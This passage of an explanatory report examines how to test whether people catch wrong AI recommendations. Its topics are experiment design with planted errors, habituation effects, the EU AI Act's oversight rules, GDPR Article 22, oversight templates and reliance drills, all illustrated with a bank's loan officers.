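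A cheaper solution is to run the test in two parts, one with a share of errors close to the real share and one with a much higher share. The realistic part gives a rough estimate of the correction rate at work, and the part with frequent errors gives a precise comparison of, say, two screen designs. If the correction rate barely changes between the two parts, the bank can use just the higher share of errors in later tests.

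The realistic part should come first, because a practice session full of errors could make officers unusually alert for the test that follows. Such a session could act like a measure that Wolfe and colleagues tried against the low-prevalence effect, in which they inserted short bursts of trials where targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven measures that raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Making people respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together.

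### What repeated exposure does

Even a realistic test shows only how people behave during the test. As they keep working with an AI, they may learn when to trust it, grow tired of its alerts or stop questioning it. A thesis by Zhang reports experiments in which lay people relied too much on an AI, particularly in difficult decisions and after repeated interactions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites studies in which early mistakes by an algorithm made people sceptical of it later. Experimenters should therefore randomise when the errors occur.

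Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose that trials estimate four effects. The table applies these to a hypothetical bank after six months. Officers who have never had recommendations decide 80% of files correctly, compared with 88% for those who see one for the first time that day, 84% for those who have always had them, and 74% for those who have just lost them.

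| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had recommendations, against never | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Immediate | First recommendation today, against never | 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Habituation | Always had recommendations, against first today | 84 − 88 = −4 |
| Skilling | Recommendations removed today, against never | 74 − 80 = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Most trials aim to measure only the global effect. A bank that did so here would see a gain of four points, but would not know that the benefit had halved in six months or that its officers had become worse at deciding alone. A trial can test Bainbridge's concern about fading skill by measuring the skilling effect.

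If recommendations do harm at first and help later, Wang and Baiocchi advise training people in realistic sessions before they handle real cases, or making the system easier to learn. If recommendations help at first but the benefit then shrinks, people may be relying on the system too much or ignoring it too often. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Planting errors in the recommendations would also help, because growing overreliance lowers the correction rate and growing disregard raises the false override rate.

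A trial's design determines which effects it can measure. In a common design, each person either always or never gets recommendations. This is the most efficient way to estimate the global effect, but it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation.

Another common design shows or hides the recommendation at random for each case, as in the Wisconsin bail study. Its weakness is that people who see recommendations only half the time form a weaker habit of agreeing with them than they would at work. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the increase in agreement with the AI is proportional to how often the person has recently seen its advice. If seeing a recommendation on every file would eventually make a bank officer agree with the system 20 percentage points more often than at first, seeing it on half her files would produce an increase of only about 10 points.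 The trial would therefore underestimate how often she will agree with the system when the bank uses it for every file.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design with four groups. One group always sees the system's recommendations and another never does. A third starts without them and gets them at staggered times, and a fourth starts with them and loses them at staggered times. At each point, the trial can compare people who are new to the system with those who are used to it, and people who have just lost it with those who never had it. The system records its recommendation even when nobody sees it.

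The design needs many participants. Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for dividing them so that the worst possible error is as small as it can be. If a bank treats each month as one period, 40 officers over four months would divide roughly as follows:

| Group | Officers |
|---|---|
| Never have recommendations | 7 |
| Always have recommendations | 6 |
| Get them in month 2, 3 or 4 | 5, 5 and 6 |
| Lose them in month 2, 3 or 4 | 3, 4 and 4 |

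In the last month, only 13 of the 40 officers would contribute to the estimate of the global effect, and only 11 to the estimate of the skilling effect. Wang and Baiocchi accept that an organisation with few decision-makers may prefer the simpler design in which each person either always or never receives recommendations. Their method also assumes that one person's decisions don't depend on what colleagues see. Officers who share a room and discuss their files would break that assumption, so a bank might have to assign whole branches to each group, which would require even more officers.

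### When should people learn whether they were right?

At work, a loan officer finds out late or never whether a decision was right. A test that marks each answer immediately lets her learn from her results in a way her job doesn't.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 participants each commanded five aircraft in a naval game lasting up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the participant's carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. Participants could follow or change both recommendations, and they saw their score only at the end of the game.

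Scores depended mainly on when participants sent aircraft to defend. Holding them back and sending them gradually worked best, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, participants who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. They made this switch much less often after a good game (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong decisions, and in effect the wrong adviser.

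Delayed feedback is a plausible cause, but the experiment can't establish it because nobody received feedback after each decision. Two advisers, 30 seconds per decision and a fast-moving battle might have caused the same confusion even with immediate feedback. Participants could also see some of what was happening during the game. A stronger test would randomly assign people to learn the result either after each decision or only at the end, with the same advisers and the same errors.

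The study is still a useful warning about tests that give people only a total score. An officer who is told at the end of the day that she decided 34 of 40 files correctly doesn't know which six she got wrong, or whether she should have trusted the system more or less. She may then change something that didn't cause her mistakes.

A test can separate learning from measurement, as Benk and Miller did by giving feedback during a training phase and none in the phase they scored. The choice of which cases get feedback also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* treats the share of positive cases among items with feedback as a separate choice from their share in the real work, because the share in the feedback can change how common people think such cases are. A bank that gives officers feedback only on files with wrong recommendations might therefore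 teach them that the system is usually wrong.

### A test plan for the loan officer

Suppose the loan officer's bank wants to know how many wrong recommendations its officers correct, and it estimates from its records that the system is wrong on about 5% of files. The bank has 45 officers available for three days each. It starts with 240 old applications. For 90 of them, it prepares a second version that is identical except for a wrong recommendation.

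| Day | Files per officer | Wrong recommendations per officer | Total wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | None | None |
| Realistic share of errors | 40 | 2 | 90 |
| Frequent errors | 40 | 10 | 450 |

A random half of the officers work without the AI on their first day and with it, at its realistic error rate, on their second. The others do these two days in the opposite order. The day with frequent errors comes last for everyone, so that it can't make them more watchful on the realistic day. No officer sees the same file twice.

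On the realistic day, each of the 90 wrong recommendations goes to a different file, and no officer gets more than two. With a ρ of 0.1, this is just enough to estimate a correction rate near 70% to within 10 points. On the day without the AI, ten of each officer's files come from the same set of 90. The bank can include so many because an officer who sees no recommendations can't tell which files the system gets wrong.

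Each of the other choices follows from a principle above or in an earlier section:

| Choice | Principle |
|---|---|
| Working officers use their normal screen, with twelve minutes per file | Make the same demands as the job (*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*) |
| Three senior lenders settle each file separately, without seeing the recommendation | Fix the ground truth independently |
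| Some officers get the right version of a file and others the wrong one | Separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case (Matzen and colleagues) |
| Wrong approvals and wrong refusals, of several kinds, some not covered in training | Test recovery from unexpected failures (AI Frontiers) |
| The evidence against most wrong recommendations is in the file | Make errors discoverable, and report the exceptions separately |
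| Separate results for salaried, self-employed and other applicants | Don't average over strong and weak performance (AI Frontiers) |
| The usual pay, and the usual written report for each override | Keep the incentives of the job |
| Practice on the controls only, and no results until the third day is over | Keep learning and measurement apart (Benk and Miller) |
| A random half of the officers say whether they think each recommendation is right | Measure detection, and check whether asking changes behaviour |
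| A questionnaire after each day, including a guess at how many recommendations were wrong | Record felt as well as actual control |
| A minimum correction rate and a maximum false override rate, in writing before the test | Don't set the threshold after seeing the results |

The idea of asking for a guess comes from Matzen and colleagues, who asked participants at the end how often the AI had been right. An officer who thinks all forty recommendations were right has probably missed both errors, even if she felt in control.

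Suppose officers decide 360 of the 450 difficult files (80%) correctly without the AI. With it, they correct 45 of 90 wrong recommendations (50%) on the realistic day and 306 of 450 (68%) on the day with frequent errors. The bank would have good evidence that wrong recommendations lead its officers to make mistakes they would not make alone. The 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and even 61% would be well below 80%. The rise to 68% suggests that frequent errors made officers more watchful, though by the third day they had also had more practice. A bank with more officers could separate these two explanations by giving some of them a second realistic day instead of the day with frequent errors. It would also have to compare false overrides on the realistic day with those on the day with frequent errors.

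The test takes 135 days of officers' time. If the senior lenders need half an hour per file, they will spend 360 hours in total. This is expensive for one bank, but several banks that buy the same system could share the files and the cost.

A three-day test can't show what happens after months of use. If the bank has not yet given the system to everyone, it can assign officers at random to work with or without it for six months, then test four groups on the same day. Of the officers who had the system, one group keeps the recommendations on test day and another loses them. Of those who worked without it, one group sees recommendations for the first time and another still sees none. With 45 officers in each group, the bank could estimate Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect on the difficult files to within about 7 points, because officers who see no recommendations can each judge ten of those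 files. Its estimate of the difference in correction rate between new and habituated users would have a margin of error of about 15 points, because each of those officers would see only two wrong recommendations. The bank would notice if habit had cut the correction rate from 70% to 40%, but could easily miss a fall to 60%.

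## How can human control be checked at work, and what does the law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires effective human oversight of the AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that score people for credit. The Act does not expressly require the bank to run the three-day test, which would take 135 days of the officers' time. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint Article 14 and ask how anyone could check whether an organisation complies with it.

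### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

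The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, especially when it makes recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
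- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

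The provider has to make these five things possible for the loan officer, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations she must catch. The second item, awareness of automation bias, is especially easy to satisfy on paper. An officer may know about the bias and still accept every wrong recommendation, and planted errors lowered scores even among the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. A regulator could reply that awareness does little to reduce risk, which is the article's stated aim, unless it changes what the officer does.

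A different article, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer, although they do not cover the overseer's intentions. They do not mention time either, but a bank that allows twelve minutes for a twenty-minute task would struggle to show that it gives its officers the necessary support.

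This division of duties can leave a gap if the provider knows about the system's weakness with self-employed applicants but the bank, which sets the officers' quota, doesn't know about it. The provider's instructions can close the gap, because the bank has to follow them. If they specify twenty minutes for each self-employed applicant, a quota of forty files a day becomes a legal problem as well as a practical one.

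### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European product-safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it does not apply to a commander's AI adviser.

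Lawmakers postponed the rules largely because the technical standards were late. Standards turn the law's general wording into requirements that companies can follow and auditors can check. In 2025, Langer and colleagues listed work by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC as still in progress, along with an international draft, ISO/IEC CD 42105. In the regulation of July 2026, lawmakers still describe the standards as delayed and ask the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

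A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If a supplier lawfully sells the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, a bank could buy another copy in 2029 without the high-risk rules applying to it. Retraining the system on new loans could end the exemption if it counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

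The European Union also relaxed a general duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment does not change Article 26, so the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system will still need the competence and training to do so.

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance, and outside bodies currently assess only the biometric systems in that annex. A refused applicant might get some help from the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. They can obtain documents kept under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider or the bank. But the documents would not show whether the officer had control unless somebody had measured it.

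### Decisions based solely on automated processing

European data protection law already applies to the bank, however old its system is. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions where a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

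Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation has a reason to add a person and claim that the rule no longer applies. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines from 2018, which require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on what makes human intervention meaningful, and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions.

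If the loan officer signs recommendations without reading the files, a refused applicant can therefore argue that no person made the decision. The bank's ordinary records may not show whether she checked the recommendations. An officer who agrees with 98% of them may be checking an accurate system carefully, or she may not be checking at all. Reading times can reveal the worst cases, because nobody can assess a file in thirty seconds if it takes twenty minutes to read. A long reading time is weaker evidence, since she may have had the file open while she was on the phone. Testing whether she catches planted errors would give better evidence, and the bank has a reason to collect it because the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply.

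### Can oversight rules legitimise faulty systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. An agency can buy a system with known defects and reassure the public that an official checks every decision. If the system then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

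Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the system. Green did not conclude that governments should remove the official and let the algorithm decide.

People sometimes do catch an algorithm's errors at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff at a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when the risk score they saw was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The finding does not establish that staff elsewhere would do the same, or that those at the hotline caught every error that mattered.

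The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that institutions should therefore expect overseers to fail and guard against it, much as democracies put checks on people in power. This answers Green only if the additional checks work, and they need testing as much as the first overseer does.

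Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general, given how much correction rates vary between experiments. But his warning about legitimacy would still apply if officers caught half of the errors, because the bank could use their presence to defend a system whose other errors reached applicants. His demand for evidence before adoption is the strongest part of the argument, and would suit a private bank as well as a government agency.

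### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to verify, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

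Checklists cost little and auditors already know how to use them, but oversight that doesn't work may still pass. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete. Even if it covered the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts and much else, it would not show whether she catches errors.

An experiment can show this, but it takes far more resources. The organisation needs people who can design and analyse studies. It may have to repeat the work when the supplier updates the system or the staff change, and a result for loan officers may not hold for radiologists. Langer and colleagues suggest that some requirements may have to rest on meta-analyses of many studies, so that each organisation doesn't have to start from scratch.

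The two kinds of evidence could look like this for the bank:

| Ability in Article 14 | Evidence for a checklist | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | The officer took the supplier's course | She can pick out the kinds of file on which the system does badly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She signed a statement about it | Her correction rate on planted errors, beside an unaided baseline |
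| Interpret the output | The manual explains "approve" and "refuse" | She can explain what a given recommendation does and does not take into account |
| Override the output | The screen has a button | Sampled overrides appear in the letters to applicants |
| Stop the system | There is a written procedure | The time staff need to halt it in an exercise |

The checklist is better for checking equipment and procedures than judgement. An inspector can see a stop button, read a procedure and try both out in an afternoon, but she cannot see whether the officer resists automation bias, so the signed statement is nearly worthless as evidence of it. The bank could save money by using a checklist for equipment and authority and running experiments only to test judgement.

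Langer and colleagues propose another combination, in which an experiment follows if the checklist results aren't clear enough. But the checklist can give clear results even when oversight is empty. A bank with a course, a signature and a button would tick every box and never have to run the experiment. It would be safer to require experiments for the riskiest uses and after major updates, and to test a random selection of other organisations.

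Both methods still require someone to decide what counts as good enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. For unfair recommendations, someone also has to choose a standard of fairness first, and no arrangement can satisfy all the common standards at once.

### An oversight template applied to hiring

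Before testing an overseer, an organisation has to know who is supposed to notice what. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for working this out. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. It then describes the oversight in the same way, including how each overseer monitors the system, assesses risks, decides and intervenes.

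One of their four worked cases is a system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. The system transcribes what applicants say and rates how well they fit the job, from 0 to 100%. Its developers trained the rating on 1,000 earlier applicants. A hiring manager uses the score to decide whom to interview in person, but may ignore it.

The template asks for the system's known weaknesses, and here the main one is transcription. Poor sound leads to mistakes in the transcript, and the problem is worse for applicants whose first language is not English. A good applicant with an accent and a cheap microphone may therefore get a low score. Three groups of people share the job of catching this:

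| Level of oversight | Who does it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Systemic | Technician | Technical benchmarks and fairness measures across groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officers | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the scoring and propose solutions |

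The separation of levels is the most useful part of the framework. The hiring manager can keep one applicant with a garbled transcript from being wrongly rejected, but she may never see enough applicants to notice that scores are lower for a whole group. The technician can see that pattern but cannot judge whether a particular applicant would be good at the job.

Gaube and colleagues report that completing the template also revealed a risk of responsibility becoming diffuse between two formally designated overseers, so the organisation needed to define their roles more clearly. For example, the technician and the compliance officers can both stop the scoring. If fairness measures get worse, the technician may wait for compliance to call it a fairness issue, while compliance waits for the technician to report it.

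The completed template leaves other problems unresolved. The hiring manager has to finish quickly, but the case lists limited time and large numbers of applicants as reasons she may miss a bad score. Everyone is to intervene at their own discretion, and the template gives no transcription error rate at which the manager must set the score aside. So an auditor could not say whether she had failed in her duty if she relied on a score from a transcript with one word in five wrong.

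Her warning tool may also cover too little. It monitors transcription errors and sound quality, but a system trained on earlier applicants can rate someone unfairly even from a perfect transcript. The tool would then give no warning, and the manager might take that as a sign that the score was sound. Its measure of transcription errors is also uncertain, because a word error rate compares a transcript with a correct version. Nobody has a correct version for a new applicant, so the tool would have to estimate the rate.

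The template can therefore help an organisation decide where to test, but it cannot predict the results. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and judged it by whether it helped them think through each arrangement. They did not compare organisations with and without it to see whose staff caught more errors. An employer could run such a test by planting a few garbled transcripts and recording whether the manager ignored the resulting scores, whether the technician noticed the problem and how long it took anyone to act.

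### Reliance drills

An organisation can also test its staff during their ordinary work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exercise in which investigators deliberately put mistakes into a real AI system's advice and see whether people notice. Those who recognise and reject the mistakes pass the drill, while those who accept them may be relying on the system too much.

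Hunter and colleagues set out five steps. The investigators first decide what kind of mistake to introduce. It should not be too obvious, but it must be serious enough that following the advice is worse than what the person would have done alone. A small mistake is enough if only accuracy matters. If speed also matters, the mistake must be serious enough to outweigh the time saved by following the advice. Investigators who don't know how serious that is can use mistakes of varying severity. Missing an obvious one is then stronger evidence of overreliance than missing a subtle one.

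The second step is to assess the risk. A drill during normal work gives the best picture of how people behave, but it can also do the most harm. Investigators should be more cautious when decisions are urgent, open-ended or irreversible, or when no later check would catch a mistake. A manager might secretly time a drill to avoid emergencies, or let some doctors suspend all drills when they think the danger is too high. Hunter and colleagues consider live drills too dangerous for some work, such as the control of nuclear weapons, and would allow drills there only in a separate training environment.

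The investigators then run the drill. In the main example, doctors use an AI system to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but medically important mistake. The email software would block all sending during the drill, and a doctor who tried to send the faulty draft would learn of the mistake immediately.

The fourth step is to look for harm. If somebody followed the faulty advice, the investigators must find and repair any damage. They should also check whether the drills make staff anxious or hurt morale. The debriefing explains the drill's purpose and lesson. In the medical example, the lesson is that doctors should neither trust the AI blindly nor disregard it. The debriefing should also discourage people from switching to unmonitored online AI tools to avoid being tested.

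The last step is to correct overreliance. A first failure leads to a warning, and repeated failures might lead to a course on checking AI output. If many people fail, the fault probably lies in how the organisation works, and the organisation could add safeguards or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI system.

Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial of drills but did not run it. In the trial, 150 or more medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions in an hour, in three groups. The first group would work without AI and the second with it. The third would use the same AI, but would also receive wrong advice on one or two unscored questions and then learn how they had done. If drills help, the third group should follow fewer of the AI's real mistakes than the second. Even a good result would show an effect only within the same hour, and a workplace needs to know whether it lasts.

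Duolingo later ran a test close to a reliance drill, in which its exam proctors upheld half of the made-up flags. The method uncovered a problem that routine accuracy checks had missed. The test does not show that drills make people more careful, because Duolingo changed the proctors' instructions before measuring again.

### What a drill can measure

Frequent errors make people more watchful, a problem that affects most other tests but not drills. If the bank's system is wrong on 5% of files, 1,000 files contain about 50 natural errors. One drill raises this to about 51, an increase no officer would notice. The officer also works with her usual screen, quota and pay, so the result reflects what she normally does.

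Drills this rare produce results slowly. An officer who decides forty files a day would get one drill every 25 working days, or about nine a year. An officer who catches 90% of errors has a 61% chance of failing at least one of nine drills, while one who catches only half has a 50% chance of passing the first. If the bank judged officers on a single result, it would often warn the wrong person.

Drills work much better for a whole department. Forty-five officers decide 1,800 files a day, so together they would see nearly two drills a day. In about ten weeks, the bank could estimate a correction rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points. This would take less than 20 hours of the officers' time, plus the work of preparing the files. Drills are therefore better suited to judging a screen, a quota or a training course than individual officers.

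A failed drill is also weaker evidence of overreliance than it seems, because the officer might have made the same mistake without the AI. To address this, the bank could choose files that comparable officers nearly always decide correctly on their own. It also has to count how often officers wrongly override the AI on ordinary files.

Article 14 could give drills a legal basis. A provider may identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the instructions for use. If the provider included drills in those instructions, the bank would have to run them. If the instructions didn't include drills, the bank would be wise to ask the provider before altering the system's output.

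### False threats in airport scans

Airports have long done something similar. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. It then shows the screener that the object was fake, whether she reported it or missed it. The airport gets a record of how many fake threats each screener found during normal work.

Hofer and Schwaninger studied what these records can show about individual screeners in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). They recommended using a large, representative library of threats and pooling results over enough images for statistical analysis. They also advised accounting for each image's difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is harder to find than a gun lying flat. The same advice applies to a bank comparing officers by their drills.

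It is much harder to find out whether false threats help screeners find real ones. Real bombs are too rare to compare detection rates before and after, and nobody records the weapons that screeners miss. The low-prevalence effect suggests that false threats might help, because they make targets more common. But when Wolfe and colleagues tried bursts of frequent targets, false alarms also rose, which at an airport would mean searching more innocent passengers' bags.

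The comparison has limits because the screener has to find an object in a picture, while the loan officer has to reject advice she has already received. A false bomb in the picture also puts nobody in danger, because the screener can still check the real bag. A false loan recommendation may harm the applicant if the officer accepts it.

### Objections to drills

The most serious objection is the danger to third parties, which depends on what happens after the person accepts the bad advice. The bank can nearly eliminate this danger by putting old, settled files into the officers' queue, as Duolingo did with old exam sessions, because no applicant is waiting for the answer. The bank would have to prepare the files carefully, since an officer might recognise an old file by its dates or try to telephone the applicant. Old cases are harder to use in hospitals, because a nurse can see whether there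 is a patient in the bed. Hospitals would do better to use a simulation for anything urgent.

Drills also deceive staff. An organisation can reduce the deception by telling staff in advance that drills will happen, without saying when. This warning may make them more watchful, which would spoil a single measurement. But if drills are permanent, the extra care is part of normal work, and the result remains valid for as long as the drills continue. The bank should also tell officers what it will do with the results. Officers who expect punishment have good reason to hide their mistakes, and disciplining them for errors they miss in twelve minutes would blame them for a time limit that the bank's own quota created.

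Hunter and colleagues compare drills to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Training people as soon as they fell for a fake email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more susceptible. Spotting a scam differs from judging a loan, but the result is a good reason to test whether warnings after a failed drill change behaviour before relying on them.

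The third objection is that people who have been caught out by a drill can overcorrect and start to distrust good advice. This can do more harm than the drills do good. Suppose drills raise the officers' correction rate from 50% to 60% and their false override rate from 5% to 7%. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, officers correct five more errors but also reject 19 more correct recommendations. Debriefing is meant to prevent overcorrection, and the bank can check whether it does by tracking both rates. The bank might still accept the 19 extra mistakes if they were all small loans approved wrongly and the five corrections saved people like the plumber from a wrong refusal.
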